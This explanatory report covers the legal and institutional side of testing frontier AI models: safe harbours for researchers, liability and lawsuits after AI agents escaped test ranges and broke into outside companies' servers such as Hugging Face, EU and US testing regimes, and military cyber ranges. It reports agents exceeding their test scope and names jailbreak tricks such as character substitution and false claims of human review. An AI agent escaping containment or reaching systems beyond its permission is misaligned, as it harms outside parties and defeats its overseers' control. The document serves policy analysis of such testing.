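Independent researchers often test systems without being hired by the developer. If a model is available to download, they can attack a copy on their own computer, restricted mainly by the licence. To test a model that runs only on the developer's servers, they need an account, which requires accepting the developer's terms of use. These terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or produce harmful material, but testing the safeguards requires trying to do both.

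Under a US Justice Department policy adopted in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The researcher's only purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and the findings must be used mainly to make such systems safer. The policy helps, but it is only guidance for federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a developer from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law. It is also unclear what counts as a "security flaw". A method for extracting other users' conversations surely does, but evidence that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women may not.

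Copyright law is another obstacle. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, including one for good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused, on the Copyright Office's advice that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from developers' terms and account bans, not section 1201.

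In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a filter can't distinguish a researcher's requests for malware from a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or at least offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

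One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. This is a minor problem for the legal promise, which depends on what the person did, so someone who sold the stolen data would not qualify. It is a bigger problem for the technical promise, because the applicant may already have the malware by the time an appeal panel discovers the fraud. Vetting people first reduces that risk but tends to favour those with a university post, and a developer that does the vetting can leave out its critics. Longpre and colleagues make a similar complaint about developers' existing researcher-access programmes, which they consider too few, too poorly funded and not independent enough.

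A developer's promise also covers only the developer's own rights, so it can't waive those of a customer whose data the researcher sees, or bind a prosecutor. The 2024 proposal was not designed for research that uses agents, where an agent testing one company's chatbot may reach another company's servers. A safe harbour for that work should probably require researchers to contain their agents as well as act in good faith.

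Developers have since adopted parts of this, mostly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic began paying invited researchers in 2024 for jailbreaks that work across many harmful subjects. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard commitment companies can adopt for good-faith research on their AI systems. It includes a promise not to take legal action and limited exemptions from restrictive terms. A bounty is narrower than what Longpre and colleagues wanted because it usually protects only work on the products and types of flaw the company lists.

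### Who answers for an agent that exceeds its scope?

An agent can't be a defendant, so a criminal court must decide whether a person or a company had the state of mind that the offence requires. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that federal prosecutors bringing a CFAA case must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to attack an outside company.

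Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like "a criminal indictment". Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work partly for the company's benefit, because the court attributes the employee's intent to the company. An AI agent may have no intent to attribute. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with years of experience in hacking cases, told TechCrunch that an agent is not like an employee, and that victims probably could not persuade a court that a language model "intended" to break in.

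Several former federal officials also doubt that the CFAA applies. Leonard Bailey, who led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department and helped develop its good-faith research policy, told Johnson that they would not look to a CFAA charge under the current statute. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports that Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the attacks.

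Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know this might happen, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least "knowing". That inference seems too quick under the statute, because knowing that some agents escape is different from knowing that a particular agent is inside someone else's server. The argument would be much stronger against a company that saw its agent on an outsider's machine and left it running.

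Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless" in testing its agents. If the CFAA is one of them, recklessness alone would not be enough, because the Act's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Similarly, someone can commit the section 3 offence in the UK Act by being reckless about whether they will impair a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

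Officials have shown little interest in bringing a test case. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would pursue people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. At that time the FBI had not announced any investigation of the incidents.

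### The lawsuits

Civil courts can act without proof of a crime, and the companies that suffered the break-ins would be the natural plaintiffs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told CNN that he thought companies should be accountable for such mistakes but that he didn't want to sue OpenAI, although others have gone to court.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, arguing that the company is "responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the legal theory rests on two state laws. California's computer-crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". The other law,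 in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

That second law removes a defence, but LASST still has to prove its claim, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Under the same law, a defendant can argue that the harm was not foreseeable. LASST also has to show that it was injured itself, and cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST is asking for a court order against further unauthorised access, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

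California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue without having suffered an injury, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, and asks for financial penalties. It focuses on OpenAI's decisions, which avoids the question of the agents' intent. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that they had got out, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The warnings that OpenAI's staff received in May and June make this a serious argument, but no court has yet tested the allegations.

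Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a broader suit, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LASST is among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

### Should Congress lower the standard of proof?

Much of this disagreement is about how blameworthy someone must be to be legally responsible. Suppose a contractor accidentally leaves Marlow's range connected to the internet, and the agent breaks into a florist's website.

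| Standard | What the other side must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or intent | Someone knew the agent was accessing the florist's site without permission | Nobody is liable |
| Recklessness | Someone saw a serious risk and took it anyway | Depends on earlier warnings |
| Negligence | A careful tester would have done more | Liable, if nobody checked the connection |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the harm | Liable, even after careful checks |

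The hacking statutes are in the first row, at least for the break-in itself. Ordinary state injury law often uses the third. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm thinks state injury law could work here, as could the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair business practices, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

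Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would amend the CFAA to create both criminal and civil liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, but an evaluator such as Irregular is normally just the operator and would face the more lenient rule. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), but neither her bill nor the Senate one has become law.

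Strict liability would give testers a strong reason to keep ranges closed, and would compensate outsiders who never agreed to take part. It would also make dangerous-capability tests more expensive, and a small evaluator might stop doing them. A negligence rule would treat careful testers more leniently, but courts would first have to decide what careful testing is. On that question, litigants are likely to cite ASD's November guidance and the companies' published promises. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

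### Does the EU's AI Act cover tests?

The AI Act regulates how developers manage risk and doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most powerful models with fines of up to 3% of a developer's yearly sales.

The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations could open in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

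Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, seems to fit that description well. The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes by accident isn't obviously part of such a trial.

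Stanciuc attributes the opposing argument to people familiar with the Commission's plans, who say the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if nothing before release counted. One could reply that the duty applies only to companies already selling such a model in the EU, and only to that model.

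Whether the exclusion applies may therefore depend largely on when each test took place. It covers work *before* release, so it would be hard to apply to a test of a model already on sale in the EU, and the incidents involved several models at different stages. Even if the companies won this point completely, other EU law would still apply, because Article 2(8) requires excluded research to comply with it.

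## Who gets to test unreleased models, and on what terms?

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees or a law compels access, because the developer controls every copy. In the US and Britain, access depends on the developer's agreement. The European Commission can demand access, but that power is clearest for models already on the EU market.

### The US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that assessed Kimi K3 with AISI, has testing agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI date from May 2026.

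NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where an intelligence agency could try attack methods it wouldn't show to a contractor.

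The number of evaluations is weak evidence of their value, because NIST's announcement doesn't name the models or describe what changed as a result. At least one result is public. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that work with CAISI revealed ways around Anthropic's safeguards, such as substituting characters or claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and that Anthropic then fixed these flaws.

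CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose fairly easily. It is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic shares to become its director but lost the job after four days, when White House officials raised concerns about Burns's ties to the company.

A second US arrangement covers only hacking ability. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

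The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes a delay in signing to objections from industry. The 30 days are a maximum. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, but the order's wording would also allow the developer to wait until 27 February. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to solve AISI's Zero Energy range, so two days of access would leave time for only one such run on each copy of the range.

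The administration finished the detailed framework by 3 August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. A White House official did not immediately say which measures the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

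However, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent the White House joint comments on it. The article adds that the framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. That is a large gap, because a developer can't recall a downloadable model if a test later shows it is dangerous.

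There is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret: detailed tests of hacking ability could help criminals improve their own systems. That reason is much weaker for the rules, because the government could publish who runs the tests, what follows from a high score and how a developer can appeal without publishing any of the tasks. Five Democratic senators asked about most of this in August, and also whether independent experts would take part. In September, a coalition argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needs to see the framework because it is considering laws on the same subject.

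Secrecy also makes the results less useful to customers. If Marlow Parcels were choosing a model for its security desk, it might learn that the government had tested one of the candidates, but not what the tests were, what counted as a pass or how the other candidates compared.

### Can the US government stop a release?

The June order explicitly does not create a licensing system. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

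The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that no law authorises. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the lack of public rules and court review, which would let a president favour one company over another.

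"Licensing" overstates what the order says but fairly describes how a developer might experience it. The government can't lawfully require a test under the framework, but a company that refuses one knows the government can impose export controls and has done so before. Anthropic was again offering a Fable model to customers by the end of August, so the controls did not keep that product line off the market for long.

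### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI tests models with developers' permission, often with safeguards off. It isn't a regulator and has no legal power to demand a model or block its release. Sometimes AISI publishes the results, and sometimes the developer does, as Anthropic did with AISI's results for Claude Opus 5.

AISI's access also depends on the US government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An unnamed US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

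The White House wanted time to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Both companies had launched the models two days before Politico's report, which makes this reason less convincing, though it would be sensible for a short delay while a model is secret. AISI lost the chance to test the models before release, while ordinary users got the versions with safeguards.

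The administration reversed the decision in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November. The episode was short, but a similar request could come again, and AISI would have no legal way to resist it.

### The European Commission

The Commission is the only tester discussed here that can compel a developer to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, and a warning from its scientific panel can prompt such an investigation.

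The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can do the testing itself or appoint outside experts, who must be independent of every AI provider. A developer that refuses access can be fined under the Act. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers are strongest after a model goes on sale. Because it is disputed whether the Act covers research before release, a developer could argue that the Commission has no right to access an experimental model the developer never intends to sell. The Act also doesn't explicitly entitle the Commission to a version without safeguards, although the phrase "other technical means" might cover one.

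The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models comes closer to requiring tests before release. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators of their own choosing test their riskiest models. Developers can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified.

### Outside auditors and private testers

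On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House that includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia did, though they were not among CAISI's five partners in May.

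The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

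Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish an audit or give the auditor a model before release. An auditor might attack a model in a range, or might only check that the company followed its own procedures. An auditor who only checked procedures could have found that OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the June alarm, but would learn little about what the model can do.

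Private testers get access through their own arrangements with developers. Irregular usually runs tests in its own environments, and it published its scores for GPT-6 Astra. METR's staff got internal records for the report they co-wrote on the Hugging Face attack, and the terms let OpenAI remove non-public information.

These testers must now also accept conditions on how they work. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. It had resumed them by 31 August, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices include containing and monitoring the model and confirming that each task is solvable.

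Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests, and each is a reasonable response to something that went wrong. Still, the practices give the developer some influence over what outsiders measure. For example, if Anthropic and a tester can't find a reliable way to stop runs with internet access, the test has to run offline, and its results may understate what the model can do.

### Vetted defenders

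Some organisations get early or less restricted access for defensive work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also gives some partners Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards, and is writing separate practices for them.

The June order tells US agencies to help extend such access to operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations rarely have large security teams, so they may gain the most from a capable model but may also be the least able to contain one.

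Defenders can learn a lot about a model by using it, but this is a poor substitute for testing it. A bank that asks a model to search its payment software wants to find flaws in the software, so it has little reason to repeat an attack 60 times to measure the model's success rate. It may also want to keep what the model finds private.

### The terms compared

| Tester | Legal basis | Who chooses the tester | Depth of access | Where the test runs | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
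|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Government, with the developer's consent | Frequently without safeguards | Can be a classified setting | Terms not public | Developer |
| August 2026 US framework | Voluntary, under the June order | Government | Up to 30 days' early access | Not public | Benchmark is classified | Developer |
| AISI | Voluntary arrangements | Government, with the developer's consent | Often without safeguards | Usually AISI's own platform | AISI and developers both publish some results | Developer |
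| Accord auditors | Voluntary pledge | Developer | Not specified | Not specified | No duty to publish | Developer |
| European Commission | AI Act | Commission | Programming interface, source code or other technical means | Not fixed by the Act | Commission, within confidentiality rules | Commission, for the EU market |
| Irregular and METR | Agreement with the developer | Developer | Varies; can include models without safeguards or internal records | Tester's environment or the developer's premises | Tester, subject to the agreement | Developer |
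| Vetted defenders | Developer's terms | Developer, sometimes with government | Early access, in some cases without safeguards | Defender's own systems | Depends on the terms | Developer |

The last column covers only what each arrangement allows. The US government can still use export controls on an American model, whoever tested it.

### Are hand-picked testers independent?

Developers and security officials want to limit access to a few vetted testers, because a model without safeguards will help anyone with access write malware or attack a company. Anthropic adds that cyber tests are unusually likely to produce dangerous behaviour, since they reward persistence and are run many thousands of times.

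The risk of an accident grows with the number of testers, even if all of them are careful. Suppose each organisation that has a model with its safeguards off has a 1% chance per year of leaking it or letting it attack an outsider. With five organisations, the chance of at least one leak or attack in a year is about 5%. With 50, it is about 39%, and probably higher in practice, since organisations added later are likely to have less experience.

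The summer's incidents support this concern, but they also show the limits of vetting. Agents escaped or misbehaved in tests run by OpenAI, Irregular and AISI, all of which would pass almost any check of identity and expertise. Checking how testers contain their agents, along the lines of Anthropic's practices, would have been more useful. An independent university team that passed such a check might be safer than a well-known firm that failed it.

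Independent researchers object more to being vetted by the company whose model they are testing than to vetting itself. A tester that depends on a developer for its next contract, or for access to the next model, has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Longpre and colleagues made a similar complaint about researcher-access programmes in 2024. SecureWorld warns that voluntary reviews tend to reflect the interests of the companies that help shape them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

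There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the choice of tester matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly placed some factories under a different system. A central fund paid their auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

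The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the factories. Rechecking may have mattered just as much, and it is harder with an unreleased model because a second tester also needs access. No comparable experiment exists for AI testing, and nobody has shown that Irregular or METR softened a result to please a developer.

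A developer that chooses which results to publish can mislead the public even if every tester is honest. Suppose an agent completes a range 30% of the time, and five testers each run ten attempts. Each tester has about a 15% chance of seeing no more than one success. If the developer published only the lowest of the five scores, there would be about a 55% chance that the published score was 1 in 10 or less.

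Companies generally choose and pay their own financial auditors, as developers can point out, but US law limits what else those auditors can sell to the company, and a separate board inspects their work. The dated commitments in the White House accord include nothing similar.

The two sides' demands are more compatible than they seem. A government could vet a small pool of testers for skill and the ability to keep a model contained, then assign one to each model, with the testers paid from a fund that all developers contribute to. The tester could publish its main findings after a fixed period, leaving out only dangerous details. This would limit the number of copies of each model and prevent developers from choosing a lenient tester or suppressing results.

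The pool would be hard to fill. Many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, as Burns had, and a strict rule against past ties would exclude them. It would be more practical to ban current shares and contracts and require a waiting period for former employees. Government testers aren't automatically neutral either, since an administration may be in a dispute with one developer or eager for another to succeed.

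Many tests also don't require a dangerous version of the model. Researchers who want to know whether safeguards hold, or whether a model gives some patients worse medical advice, can use the version the public will get. Security is a weak reason to refuse them that version a week or two before release.

Congress could set some of the rules for testing unreleased models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, that would set up evaluations under a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law as of 4 December 2026.

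## How do military and national cyber ranges work?

The main US military cyber range lets weapons programmes and cyber units attack copies of their own networks with live malware. Unlike AISI's ranges, it serves many outside customers, and it may keep each customer's events secret from the others.

DARPA developed the first version, the National Cyber Range, between 2009 and 2012. Pentagon organisations ran seven large experiments on it during a one-year trial, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *National Cyber Range Completes Beta Phase*. In October 2012, DARPA handed it to the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges. *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2016) lists the four hard problems behind DARPA's design: keeping events at different secrecy levels apart, copying complex networks quickly, automating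 the work, and returning every machine to a clean state.

By 2015 the National Cyber Range in Orlando, Florida, could imitate a network of up to 40,000 machines and run four events at once, at classification levels up to Top Secret. Its director reported that automation had cut the time for some work from weeks or months to hours or days (Christensen, 2015, *The National Cyber Range*).

The range has since become the National Cyber Range Complex, still under the same office. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* describes several facilities joined by a secure network that keeps classification levels separate. One is a 10,500-square-foot building in Charleston. According to OODA Loop, staff plan events in one half and run them in the other, a secure facility for highly classified work.

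### One event, from request to clean-up

Suppose the US Army is about to buy software that plans fuel deliveries, including a model that predicts which units will run short. Its managers want to know whether an intruder on a fuel supplier's network could corrupt the predictions. Testing this on the real network could leave troops without fuel. The main steps in this invented example follow the range's published procedures from 2015 and 2016.

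To plan a test, the managers contact the range and hold technical meetings with its test directors. They agree on goals, assumptions and what data to collect before anyone builds anything. Tamburello recommends starting with a cyber tabletop, a cheap war game played as a discussion. Participants sort threats into those the team must test, those that need more analysis, and those that pose too little risk to be worth testing. False data from a supplier would probably go in the first group.

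The meetings produce a written test specification, and a monthly review adds the event to the schedule. Customers choose how much range staff do, from providing a working network and wiping it afterwards to doing nearly everything. The Pentagon funds the range centrally, so customers pay only for their own staff, travel, special equipment and the system under test. This makes it harder for a programme to cite cost as a reason to skip testing.

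**Building the network.** Software picks machines from a common pool, connects them and installs what the specification requires. The fuel test requires two depots, a supplier and a simulated internet with web and email servers. The managers can also plug in their own planning server as a "black box" without the range needing a new security approval. Staff put any radio equipment in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Once built, the network is ready to go "range hot", according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*.

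The red team starts on the supplier's machine and tries to send false fuel figures to the Army's planners, while a blue team defends. The white cell runs the event, enforces the rules and judges the result.

If the red team spends the first day failing to get past the supplier's firewall, the white cell can give it a password for the next machine so that it can still test the model. The white cell records this help so that the final report doesn't count the step as a successful break-in. If the planning server crashes, the white cell finds out whether the attack or a fault in the range caused the crash. It can also pause the event if the red team goes outside the plan.

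One of the main reasons to use a range is that the red team can run malware that would be too dangerous on a working network, including programs that spread by themselves.

**Collecting data.** Sensors record whatever the customer specified. Here, that would include the network traffic, the figures the model received, its predictions, and when a planner first noticed something wrong. The customer owns the data, and range staff share it only if the customer asks or agrees. This probably makes programmes more willing to test a weak system there, but it keeps most results out of public view.

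After the event, the customer gets a report and range staff wipe everything the event used. Many AI ranges instead restore a snapshot between runs, which gives the next test a fair start but might not remove secret data from the disks. Leftover data would be a problem because the next event on the same hardware may have a different classification.

The range's security architecture therefore keeps simultaneous events apart. After each event, an automated tool wipes the hardware and returns it to the pool, even if the hardware has run malicious code that nobody fully understands. Without reliable wiping, the range would need a separate set of machines for each level of secrecy, and many of them would often sit idle.

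The Test Resource Management Center says wiping leaves no trace of the event or its data. It doesn't appear to have published how the tool works, how staff check the result or whether wiping has ever failed. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well wiping would contain an AI agent that tried to leave something behind.

### Who may attack US military networks?

US military red teams also work on live networks, where a mistake could disrupt real operations. The Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War, sets the rules for these teams in Instruction 8585.01 (DoD (2024)).

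A red team needs two general approvals. The NSA certifies the team after evaluating how well it can imitate an adversary and whether it can do so with minimal risk. US Cyber Command, which directs the military's cyber operations, then accredits the team to work across the boundaries between military networks. The team also needs authorisation for each event from the official responsible for the network.

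A certified team has to be able to perform three roles, unless the DoD's chief information officer grants an exception.

| Role | Where the team works | Who knows what it is doing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Systems the military is buying | Sometimes everyone, including the system's owner | Find weaknesses and show their effects |
| Assessor | Live networks | Only "trusted agents" | See how well the network and its defenders hold up |
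| Aggressor | Networks used in an exercise | The exercise's controllers | Train the defenders |

Trusted agents are insiders who know about the attack and help coordinate it. To keep it secret from the defenders, they sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't reveal the targets, methods or start time without permission. Red teams report their activity to a military headquarters, which can check whether a suspicious connection comes from them or from a real attacker.

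In an exercise, the "exercise control cell" does much of a white cell's job. The aggressors work closely with this cell, follow the exercise's rules of engagement, and can disrupt operations only as far as the cell authorises.

Afterwards, the attacked organisation gets a description of the weaknesses, how the red team used them and what harm the team could have done. It must then write a plan with dates for fixing them. It must also delete any lists of the red team's internet addresses and digital signatures, and unblock those addresses. Otherwise, its defenders might stop the next exercise by recognising the red team's computers, which would not help them against a real enemy.

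The instruction defines a red team as a group of military, civilian or contractor personnel. An AI agent is none of these, so it would presumably count as one of the team's tools. Cyber Command is responsible for a standard process for developing those tools, which is meant to make them safe and reliable. That process could reasonably cover agents too, but it would have to account for a tool that chooses its own next step.

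### How does a training range differ from a test range?

Unlike tests, which measure systems, training is meant to improve people. The military's cyber forces train on the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, a standard platform where individuals and teams practise skills and rehearse missions.

Training and testing require different attacks. In training, DoD wants aggressors to work at a pace suited to the trainees. If the defenders of the fuel network are new, the red team might move slowly and make enough noise for them to find it. The defenders learn more this way, but their success would be poor evidence that the fuel software is secure. A test of the software should use an attacker as capable as the threat it will face, even if the defenders lose too quickly to learn much.

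Training and testing ranges also need different records. Trainers want to know what each defender saw and why they reacted as they did, while testers want to repeat the same attack after changing one part of the system. The National Cyber Range can be used for both training and testing, and has supported training exercises with thousands of remote users.

The training platform is one of six main parts of Cyber Command's planned collection of systems for cyber operations. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, examines whether systems work for their users in realistic conditions. Its report *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* describes regular operational tests of the platform in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). But DOT&E found that testing of the parts had been too limited to judge how effective or usable they were, and nobody ran an operational test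 of the whole collection that year.

### Too few ranges and red teams

In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E asks for more red teams, more trained test staff and better ranges for military testing. The ranges need realistic copies of target networks, imitations of enemy forces, and background traffic that mixes harmless and malicious activity. Test teams also need more people who understand cloud systems, radio links, and the use of AI in cyberattack and defence.

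The shortage dates back to at least fiscal 2022, when DOT&E described a persistent lack of red-team staff and resources. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E said that demand for more realistic exercises required additional teams.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes one way to get more out of the existing red teams. A team keeps its access to a network for a long time and uses it in several exercises, instead of breaking into a new network for each one. This saves work and is closer to how a foreign intelligence service would behave. DOT&E's assessment programme ran six such campaigns in fiscal 2025.

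Red teams may also have to wait for permission, and exercises limit how damaging their simulated attacks can be. More staff alone wouldn't solve either problem. DOT&E has been working with the people in charge of military missions to get faster approvals, especially on sensitive networks. It also wants exercises to allow more damaging simulated attacks, provided they don't put real missions at undue risk.

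The size of the shortage is hard to judge from public documents. The DoD instruction requires military organisations to report each year how many red-team requests they couldn't meet, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to publish the total. DOT&E's report gives the number of assessments it carried out, but the detailed results are classified and go to the owners of the networks or missions.

Older public findings were sometimes more revealing. Christensen's briefing reproduces DOT&E's conclusions from its assessments of 16 exercises in fiscal 2014. In every exercise, at least one military mission was at high risk from attackers with only beginner to intermediate skills. Nearly every programme given a cyber test that year had significant vulnerabilities. These results are too old to describe today's networks, but they show that the Pentagon can publish a useful summary without explaining how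 to repeat an attack.

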